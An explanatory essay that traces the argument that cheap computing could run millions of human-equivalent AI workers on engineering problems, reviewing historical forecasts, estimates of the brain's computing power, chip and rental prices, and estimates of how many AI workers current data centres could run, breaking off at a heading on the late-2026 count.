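# Could cheap computing power put many human-equivalent minds to work on engineering problems?

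## The argument and its premises

Computing power has been getting cheaper for decades. According to one well-known argument about artificial intelligence (AI), the computing power of a human brain will eventually cost very little. We will then be able to run thousands or millions of artificial minds at once, each about as able as a person, and set them to work on problems in energy and engineering. Only a small number of trained people work on those problems now, so a workforce of that size ought to solve them much faster.

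### Terms

Engineers usually measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine does per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Price-performance is the speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Brain-equivalent computing is the FLOP/s that would be enough for the information processing a human brain does, whether or not anyone has the software for it. A human-equivalent worker is an amount of running AI that does, on a stated set of tasks, what one person would do in the same time. A warehouse of idle processors might therefore have a million brains' worth of computing but provide no workers, because it isn't running any AI.

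Most current AI systems are trained models. Training is the long, expensive computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on. Inference is running the model afterwards. An operator can load the weights onto many machines and run many instances of the model, called copies. Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which give the same performance with less computing or better performance with the same computing.

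Some work is parallel, meaning that several people or machines can do parts of it at the same time, and some is serial, meaning that some steps must wait for earlier ones. A turbine designer can simulate a thousand blade shapes at once, but the fatigue test can't start until the designer has chosen a blade, and adding designers doesn't make the test any shorter. If the test holds up the whole project, it is a bottleneck.

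### The premises

Spelled out, the argument needs six things to be true.

1. Computing keeps getting cheaper.
2. A brain's worth of computing is a meaningful quantity, which we can at least roughly estimate.
3. Algorithms exist that turn this much computing into a mind of human level, and we can find them.
4. We can copy such minds and run them together.
5. Their work adds up, so that a great many of them get a great deal more done than a few.
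6. A shortage of thinking is the main thing that holds engineering problems back.

We can use falling prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict when the hardware will become affordable, but nothing more. The argument also assumes that the necessary algorithms exist and that we will find them by about the time the hardware is cheap. The first assumption is easier to accept, since anyone who thinks the brain works by processing information will grant that such algorithms are possible. The second is a forecast about research, and if it is wrong, there will be no human-equivalent minds to put to work on engineering problems.

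The claims that work adds up and that thinking is scarce can be partly true. Suppose a million artificial engineers get in each other's way and achieve only what a thousand would if the work divided perfectly. That is little output for the hardware, but it is still the work of a thousand engineers. The argument then holds in a weaker form, and how much weaker has to be measured.

### Where the argument came from

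Moravec (1978) made nearly all of this argument in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. Moravec, who worked at Stanford's AI laboratory, estimated that a typical computer of the day was a million times less powerful than a brain. With computing costs falling tenfold every five years, he expected machines equal to a person to cost about a year's salary within two decades. They would be cheaper to make and maintain than people, so an employer could put more of them to work for the same money. He also pictured a mind as a program that could be copied into several similar machines. The engineering work he mainly had in mind was designing better machines. He expected multitudes of machines, employed as programmers and engineers, to make their successors smarter and cheaper. He was optimistic about the algorithms because evolution had produced moderate intelligence several times, in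 octopuses and birds as well as mammals. By 1998, no machine equal to a person was available for a year's salary.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1985) laid out a timetable of milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In the first of the later milestones, a machine reaches roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields its builders designed it for. Next comes a machine, or group of machines, with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and then one with many times that capacity. In his account, getting from one researcher to a whole community mostly meant buying more machines. He estimated that computer science had at most several thousand creative people and thought that ten thousand copies of the first machine would match them. Training the first machine would be very expensive, but training the next would cost little because its owners could transfer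 the contents of the first one's memory.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with a brain's computing power cost $10 million in 1985 and that this cost would halve every four years. After five halvings, one machine would cost about $310,000 in 2005. After ten, the price would be about a thousandth of the original, so ten thousand machines, which would have cost $100 billion in 1985, would cost about $100 million in 2025.

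From that point Solomonoff let the machines work on computing itself. Let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the yearly spending on artificial researchers, measured so that *R* = 1 would buy the equal of the human community in one year at the starting price. Then

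dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In words, the community grows by whatever the year's money buys, and the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. The constant *A* is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, which reproduces a four-year halving of cost when only the humans are at work. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date rather than just rising exponentially. If a full community costs $100 million and spending is $10 million a year, *R* is 0.1 and that date is about 11 years away. Spending ten times as much shortens the wait to 4.6 years.

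Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, and said that such results normally show where equations stop being valid. Solomonoff instead forecast a more modest hundredfold growth within those 11 years. Even that forecast depends heavily on the second equation, which is the strongest form of the premise that work adds up, in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, without limit. At a hundred times the human community, the cost of computing would have to halve about every two weeks, but new chips need new factories, which can't be built that quickly. Solomonoff was more careful about the algorithms. A general theory of problem solving had to exist before any of the purchasing could begin, and Solomonoff called this the most critical bottleneck and expected it to take from 1 to 50 years.

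Eric Drexler, an engineer and early advocate of nanotechnology, applied the argument more directly to engineering. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about machines that would build things atom by atom, but it also proposes automated engineering, in which AI systems take over design. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, gives a later version of the argument in *From Feynman to Nanofactories*. Once atomically precise factories make most goods for little more than the price of raw materials and energy, design may become the largest remaining cost. One would then want machines that design products thousands of times faster than teams of human engineers. The factories would help by making computers thousands of times more powerful and thousands of times cheaper than today's.

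This version requires only the part of human ability that goes into technical work, rather than a whole human mind, so the algorithms would have to do less than in Moravec's or Solomonoff's version. It also predicts outright that solar cells will become cheap and tough enough to use as roofing and paving, after which energy costs would no longer limit economic growth. But that prediction depends at least as much on the factories, which do not exist, as on the designers.

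Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition, made the argument popular. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2000. From this he forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing around 2023. His strongest argument for copying came from speech recognition. Researchers had spent years training one computer to recognise continuous speech, using thousands of hours of recordings, and afterwards anybody could load the trained patterns onto a personal computer in seconds. Each new human engineer, by contrast, takes about twenty years to raise and educate, however many there are already. Kurzweil also wrote that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, though people who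 repeat his dates often omit this qualification.

### The argument beside the energy problem

In May 2010 the website Resilience carried an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Staniford, *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis*. The title ranks four threats. Staniford held that each was more serious than the one to its right and would have its main effect later. Peak oil is the point when world oil production starts to decline. The singularity is the supposed moment after which machine intelligence drives change too fast for anyone to foresee the results.

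Staniford boiled Kurzweil's case down to seven steps:

1. Innovation has sped up throughout history.
2. Chips double in capacity about every two years, and no physical barrier will stop this for decades.
3. Computers are taking over one human skill after another.
4. By the mid-2030s the computers made in a single year will exceed the processing capacity of all humanity, and by the mid-2040s they will do so a billion times over.
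5. Neuroscience will by then have let us reverse-engineer the brain and run human-quality intelligence on this hardware.
6. Machine intelligence will then speed up technical progress itself.
7. The outcome will be good, because we will use the technology to improve our bodies and minds, end hunger and so on.

Staniford accepted the trend in chips and found the raw computing capacity plausible, but he was much less certain that capacity would lead to intelligence. He found the happy ending fantastical, in part because new medicines, unlike new chips, need long clinical trials.

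Staniford's writing on energy fits poorly with the premise that thinking is the scarce input. He thought wind, solar and nuclear power already yielded plenty of net energy, and that switching to them was possible in principle but would take an all-out effort. He judged peak oil to be more a social and political problem than a technical one, since people could ride scooters to work if they had to, and the danger was that they would fight over oil instead. He still wanted better renewables, smarter grids and more efficient electric cars, and more engineers would help with those. But he never proposed machine minds as the remedy. He ranked them as the largest of his four problems, because an economy that solved the others by ever more cleverness might end up with no need for most people. He also expected the machines to have their main impact after climate change had its own, in the second half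 of the century, which would be too late for them to be of much use.

### The present-day form

Most people now encounter the argument in the form Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote employee can, and carries out tasks of days or weeks without supervision. The hardware that trained the model could then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

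Moravec, Solomonoff and Kurzweil all began with the brain, estimated its computing power and asked when that much would be cheap. Amodei begins with trained models, so he doesn't need an estimate for the brain. Training a large model occupies an enormous number of chips for months, while running one copy takes a tiny share of them, so a company that has finished training already owns the hardware for a large workforce. The size of that workforce depends on how much computing a copy uses, which engineers can measure directly. Amodei's argument also doesn't require anyone to reverse-engineer a brain or find a general theory of problem solving first, because training produces the working algorithm. How able the resulting model is, and on which tasks, remains an open question.

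The later premises are as open to doubt as before. Amodei expects physical experiments, missing data and human institutions to limit what more intelligence can do, at least at first. The essay mentions energy only in a list of applications that Amodei sets aside in favour of subjects such as biology and economic development. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the definition and thought such AI might be one to two years away, though possibly much further. Amodei also asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, as a thought experiment about national security, but gave no calculation for that figure.

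### Faster, more numerous, better

"More intelligence" can mean several things, and the argument is stronger for some of them than for others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three kinds of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, much as people are smarter than other animals.

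Cheap computing most directly increases the number of workers an operator can run. Whether it also increases their speed depends on the hardware and the model, but suppose the operator could trade one for the other freely. A data centre that can run a million workers at human pace could then run 100,000 at ten times that pace, and either way it would deliver a million worker-years of effort per year. But if a project requires twenty years of thinking at human pace, and every step depends on the one before, the million workers would need twenty years to finish it, while the faster ones would need two. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives an everyday example: someone who works at ten times normal speed will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one.

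The guide also suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because the group has to divide the task and spend effort on communication. A possible exception is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. The guide discounts this because one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. Copies of a single model, however, all start with the same knowledge, so a million of them may be less varied than a few hundred human engineers.

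Quality is harder to fit into the argument, because nobody knows what it would mean to multiply it by ten. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually lead to the others, so a large enough crowd of ordinary minds might in time design a better one. Solomonoff had already guessed at a shorter route, though he had no measurements to support it. In an afterthought to the 1985 paper, he argued that a machine with *n* times the capacity would do much more than *n* times the science. Two researchers share their ideas through speech, which carries little information, and have poor access to whatever the other cannot put into words, while each part of one large machine could have access to everything in the other parts. On that view, a million brains' worth of computing might be best used to run a single mind, or a few, because a million separate workers would waste much of it.

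## How much computing equals a human brain, and what it costs

To forecast when a brain's worth of computing will be cheap, we need to know the price of computing and how much computing matches a brain. The price is easy to look up, but the amount is harder to determine because neurons don't do arithmetic. Every estimate therefore starts with some feature of the brain that we can compare with a computer, and the results range from 10¹² FLOP/s (a 1 followed by twelve zeros) to 10²¹ and beyond.

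### Scaling up from the eye

Engineers had already written programs that did roughly the job of one small piece of nervous tissue, and Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used that piece as a yardstick. It was the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the retina's work comes to

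1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because nobody has measured that fraction.

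The estimate also depends on how one scales up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for a review of all such methods. His *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) found that the factor for scaling from retina to brain could be anything from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, energy use, synapses or something else. He also objected that the retina does more than detect edges and motion; for instance, it adapts to different lighting and can anticipate movement. Neural networks that predict the retina's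 output fairly well need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight because such networks may do far more arithmetic than the job requires.

Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. A program that sorts ten images a second into 1,000 categories needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If matching a person would take a hundred times as much, and the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, then the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He called his inputs here "very made-up".

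### Counting synapses

The other common method counts signals. A neuron that fires sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. In 2001, Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his books, he used 10¹⁶ for simulating what each brain region does and 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection in more detail. By 2024 he had lowered his estimate to 10¹⁴.

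Carlsmith assumed more synapses, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, but much lower firing rates. He thought the average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, so that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computing when the neurons fire, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, adds an amount in the same range. He thought that learning would probably fit within this range too, and that other kinds of signalling, many of them slower or less precise, would not raise the total much.

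The firing rate alone accounts for much of the disagreement. If Kurzweil had used one calculation per second instead of 200, his estimate would have been 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's figure from the retina.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Experts disagree on the figure, and he warned that the science is far from settled.

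### Counting messages

Computers spend time and energy moving data as well as doing arithmetic, and brains seem to do the same. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, therefore estimates the brain's internal communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS). A computer's TEPS is the number of links it can follow each second in a huge random network. For the brain, one spike crossing one synapse counts as one link. The brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each passing 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer of the time reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS.

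This method is attractive because spikes are easier to count than whatever calculations neurons perform. But it leaves out everything that happens inside a neuron, and AI Impacts had to assume that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the benchmark.

AI Impacts converted TEPS to FLOP/s using eight top supercomputers, which performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. Carlsmith reports that this ratio puts the brain at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers happened to balance arithmetic and communication in those machines. Carlsmith also reports a lower estimate, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, based on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's loose comparison of the brain's communication with that of a single chip, Nvidia's V100.

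### Why Dettmers's figure is so much higher

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure, mainly because he thought a single neuron does far more computation. Kurzweil's multiplication counts only the calculations at the connections between neurons. Dettmers cited experiments showing that dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives signals, produce their own spikes and process information before it reaches the cell body. He therefore modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, the type of neural network that recognises images by sliding filters across them.

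Nearly all the computing in Dettmers's total takes place in the cerebellum. Its Purkinje cells have around 1,000 dendrites each, and he gave each cell a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5 numbers, where 5 is the number of time steps. He regarded the result as a lower bound because he had left out learning, proteins and changes in gene activity.

Dettmers's choice of mathematics raises his estimate. He acknowledged that brain simulators can reproduce the electrical activity of neurons with much less computation, but he rejected their method because such simulations can't learn anything. He argued against lower estimates on the grounds that brains use so much energy that evolution must have made them extremely efficient, and that it is naive to think we can do the same with much less computing. Carlsmith argued nearly the opposite, that a more efficient design may well exist because evolution had to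 fit the brain into a skull and could never redesign it from scratch.

Physics gives another reason for doubt. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. Carlsmith calculated that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, depending on the assumptions about each operation. A brain that did 10²¹ ordinary operations a second would have to be close to perfectly efficient. Dettmers could still be right, because the brain may work in some way that uses little energy but takes a computer many operations to imitate. Still, Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain requires more computing than the physical limit allows.

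### What the number means

Carlsmith explained his figure with an analogy. Suppose we want to build a bridge out of bricks, and the only bridge we can study is made of steel. We may be able to work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the same job, but we won't know the smallest number needed, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". Similarly, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough computing power, but a more efficient program might need less.

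The computing required depends mostly on how much biological detail matters. Katja Grace (2015), also of AI Impacts, quotes estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008 for emulating a whole human brain. Emulating it as a network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Adding the cells' electrical behaviour raises this to 10²², and adding their chemistry raises it to 10²⁵. Moravec went to the other extreme and estimated the computing needed by efficient programs that do the job of groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating any of them. An engineering firm doesn't need a faithful copy of a particular brain, so the relevant estimates here are those for doing tasks, most of which fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

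Even a correct figure would cover only processing speed, not memory. Moravec assumed one byte per synapse and put the brain's memory at 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers but holds only 80 gigabytes, so storing that much would take more than a thousand of them. A correct figure for speed also wouldn't establish whether anyone can write or train the software.

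### The price of computing

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The growth rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%. Epoch measures performance by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so speed gains that come only from using shorter, less precise numbers don't count.

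Performance per dollar also grew 49% a year over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. That is roughly 37 times the performance per dollar after nine years.

Each new generation of AI chips costs more than the last, but performance rises faster than price. One cause is specialisation. Since 2017, Nvidia has built its data-centre chips with circuits that only multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Performance per dollar jumps when buyers move to a new generation. It grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, took over. Nvidia's profit margins lower the average. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance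 per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025, though Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, without a seller's markup.

Most users rent hardware, and rents have not followed the same path as purchase prices. An hour on an H100 cost $6.62 on average in the second half of 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025, according to the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Then demand for AI caught up with supply. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the hourly rate on one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, while chips for rent without a contract sold out. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) records a rise from $3.85 to $4.50 at the cloud company Nebius on 1 October. Falling prices for new hardware therefore don't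 guarantee cheap brain-hours if demand is high.

### The cost of a brain-hour

Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the H100 at $4.50 an hour on demand. In October 2026 IntuitionLabs found the same chip at $3.99 from two smaller providers and at $6.88 from Amazon. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at Nebius' price an hour of brain-equivalent computing costs $4.50 times the brain's FLOP/s divided by 10¹⁵.

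| Brain-equivalent computing | H100 chips needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.01 | $0.045 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | $4.50 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | $450 |

This comparison assumes an engineer earns $50 to $100 an hour, the two figures Grace used for a human worker. The hardware costs around a thousandth of that wage at 10¹³ FLOP/s, between a twentieth and a tenth at 10¹⁵, and at least four times the wage at 10¹⁷. Hardware and engineer cost the same at about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a $50 wage, and at twice that speed for a $100 wage. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain's worth of computing is already much cheaper than an engineer's time, but at the top of his range it would cost more. On Dettmers's figure, an hour of brain-equivalent computing would take a million chips and cost $4.5 million.

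These costs assume the chip runs at the speed on its data sheet, which real programs don't reach. If a program ran at 40% of that speed, every cost in the table would be two and a half times as high, and the middle one would be $11.25. Owners pay less than renters. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, which comes to $1 an hour over three years of continuous use, not counting the rest of the server, the building and the electricity.

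### Which forecasts held up

Moravec's later hardware forecasts did well. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020 a V100, at about that price, could do up to ten times as much. In 1998 he forecast 10¹⁴ for $1,000 in the 2020s. By Epoch's figures, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2025 if spent on H100s, and about 9 × 10¹³ if spent on GB300s. The GB300 figure nearly meets the forecast if we treat 16-bit operations as equivalent to Moravec's general-purpose instructions and ignore the cost of the rest of the computer.

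His earlier predicted dates were wrong partly because he overestimated what anyone would spend. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain's computing power within about ten years, for a few billion dollars, but nobody made that effort.

J. Storrs Hall's forecast of computing prices turned out to be too cautious. In a 2007 book, he predicted that around 2020 a $1,000 machine would perform about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, his guess at what AI would need. Two years later, he wrote for the Foresight Institute that graphics chips already performed a couple of trillion operations per second for about $500 each. About fifteen of them would have reached his figure for under $8,000, which a keen hobbyist could afford.

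Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. An H100 cost about $30,000 that year, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, some 600 times less than his original figure of 2 × 10¹⁶. He had expected performance per dollar to double every year and then faster still, and he had already counted on cheaper hardware specialised for neural networks. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year from the GB300, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in about 2039. By 2024 Kurzweil had adopted a figure of 10¹⁴, and his date looks nearly right only because this target is 200 times smaller.

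That miss matters less to a business. Grace pointed out that a machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker and runs for three years is worth about $1 million, so an employer has no reason to wait until it costs $1,000. Twenty H100s, which provide enough computing to meet Kurzweil's original figure, cost about $600,000 in 2023, so the year he predicted was right for a business.

Computing prices have fallen more slowly than Grace extrapolated. She assumed that they would keep falling tenfold every four years, so that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would cost $100 an hour by about 2019 and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would cost the same by 2027. Ten H100s rented for about $66 an hour by the second half of 2023, so the first prediction had come true by then, though probably some years late. The second almost certainly won't come true, since 10¹⁸ FLOP/s cost about $4,500 an hour in late 2026. At Nebius's price, computing was then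 about 22 times cheaper than Grace's figure for 2015, whereas a tenfold fall every four years would have made it about 750 times cheaper.

Dettmers thought his estimate made a technological singularity unlikely this century, partly because he expected slow connections between processors to limit large machines. But if hourly costs followed Epoch's trend, even 10²¹ FLOP/s would cost $100 an hour by the early 2050s. For that to happen, the trend would have to last another 27 years, three times as long as the span from the P100 to the GB300.

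## How many human-equivalent workers today's computers could run

On Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 supplies a brain's worth of computing, and the largest AI companies have hundreds of thousands of such chips. To turn a stock of chips into a number of workers, we divide:

number of workers = computing available ÷ computing per worker

Analysts can use chip sales and company accounts to estimate how much computing is available. The computing needed per worker is harder to estimate, but they can approach it in three ways. They can use the brain's FLOP/s. They can take the speed at which people think in words and work out how much computing a language model needs to produce tokens that fast. Or they can give a model tasks that take a person a known time, such as an hour, and count the tokens it uses to finish them.

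### An estimate for OpenAI

Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI applied all three to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). They used press reports to estimate that OpenAI's chips had the combined speed of about 1.1 million H100s. About 44% of that capacity, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, was running models for users, and the rest was for training and experiments. Chips running models spend much of their time waiting for data, so the researchers assumed that they do only 5% to 30% of the arithmetic they are capable of. That leaves about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

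To convert FLOP to tokens, the researchers guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, uses 50 to 300 billion of its weights for each token. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and a day's computing yields between 17 and 100 trillion tokens. They also estimated the output from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. They added a quarter as much for customers who connect their own software to the model, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

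For the human side, they took a thinking speed of 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, at three quarters of a word per token, this comes to

380 × 60 × 8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens.

Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But that assumes a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, so the researchers also looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long people take to do the tasks AI models can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A workday would then use 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, their estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

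Epoch AI also compared its result with the brain method, but seems to have made an arithmetic error. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP a day by 86,400 seconds gives 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough for about 116,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says it is around 500 times smaller than the main estimate. But the main estimate is 7 million, only 60 times 116,000. A ratio of 500 would fit a main estimate of about 58 million. The article's subtitle mentions tens of millions of workers, so the ratio may be left over from an earlier draft.

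Even a factor of 60 overstates the gap, because the methods assume different working hours. The brain method assumes each artificial brain runs 24 hours a day, while the token methods divide a full day's output by what a person thinks in eight hours. At eight hours per worker, the 116,000 brains do the work of about 350,000 people, and the main estimate is 20 times larger than that.

### Why the methods disagree

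The disagreement is easier to see if we compare the computing per worker under each method. If 10²⁵ FLOP makes 19 trillion tokens, each token takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

| Method | Tokens per workday | FLOP/s per worker | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 80 million |
| Tasks, few tokens | 800,000 | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 24 million |
| Tasks, many tokens | 8 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 million |
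| Brain | none | 10¹⁵ | 350,000 |

The brain method assumes that each worker needs enough computing power for everything a brain does, including seeing and moving, and not just office work. The method is also very uncertain. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives anywhere from 3,500 to 35 million workers, so the method's results hardly conflict with those of the token methods.

The thinking-speed method gives the highest count because it assumes that the model uses no more tokens than a person for the same work. But a person thinks at a rate of roughly 30,000 tokens an hour, and on METR's tasks GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many for work that would take a person an hour. On other work, the person may need more tokens. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think while translating it.

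Counting tokens on real tasks comes closest to measuring what an employer wants to know, which is how much computing the work takes. But it only covers tasks the model can do. The 7 million workers represent 7 million people's worth of those tasks. OpenAI could not have used them to replace 7 million employees, because employees' jobs also include things GPT-5 couldn't do however many tokens it used.

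### Why memory sets the limit

Agents are usually limited by memory rather than arithmetic, which we have treated as the scarce resource so far. A language model first reads the whole input at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, along with the stored results for all the earlier text, called the KV cache. Fetching this data takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

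Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. A rack serving one user could therefore write at most about 1,150 tokens a second. Many users can share the same pass, however, and with 870 of them, each sending 8,000 tokens and getting 1,000 back, the total rises to around 670,000 tokens a second before arithmetic speed becomes the limit. These figures assume the chips run at their rated speeds. In 111 test runs, chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed.

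Agents put more strain on memory than this because they repeatedly reread their own work. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from text the model has already processed. One consultancy found that 96% of its coding agents' input was old conversation. Caching means the model doesn't have to process that text again, but the stored results have to stay in memory. Caching also makes raw token counts a poor guide to how much work agents are doing.

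We can use Epoch's figures for Kimi to estimate how many agents fit on a rack. The cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, so an agent with 262,000 tokens of history needs about 9 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB300s, the newer version, has 20.7 terabytes of memory. After the weights are loaded, it has room for about 2,200 agents, or 30 per chip. To write the next token for all of them, the chips must read the entire memory. This takes 36 milliseconds however fast the chips do arithmetic, so each agent gets at most 28 tokens a second. At 30% of the rated memory speed, each gets about 8, coincidentally the same as the human thinking speed of 380 words a minute.

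Operators can move part of the cache to slower, cheaper memory, as SemiAnalysis describes, but they have to do it efficiently or the agents will be left waiting. They also can't easily buy more of the fast kind, high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's supply of it in 2025, and the memory maker Micron expects shortages of memory in general to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

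Memory also forces a trade-off between the speed of each copy and total output. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a hypothetical model with 10 trillion weights running on 1,000 specialised chips. Packed as full as possible, the chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Set up for maximum speed, they could run only 1,000 copies, at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but there would be only 1/440 as many, so total output would fall by 93%.

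### The count in late 2026

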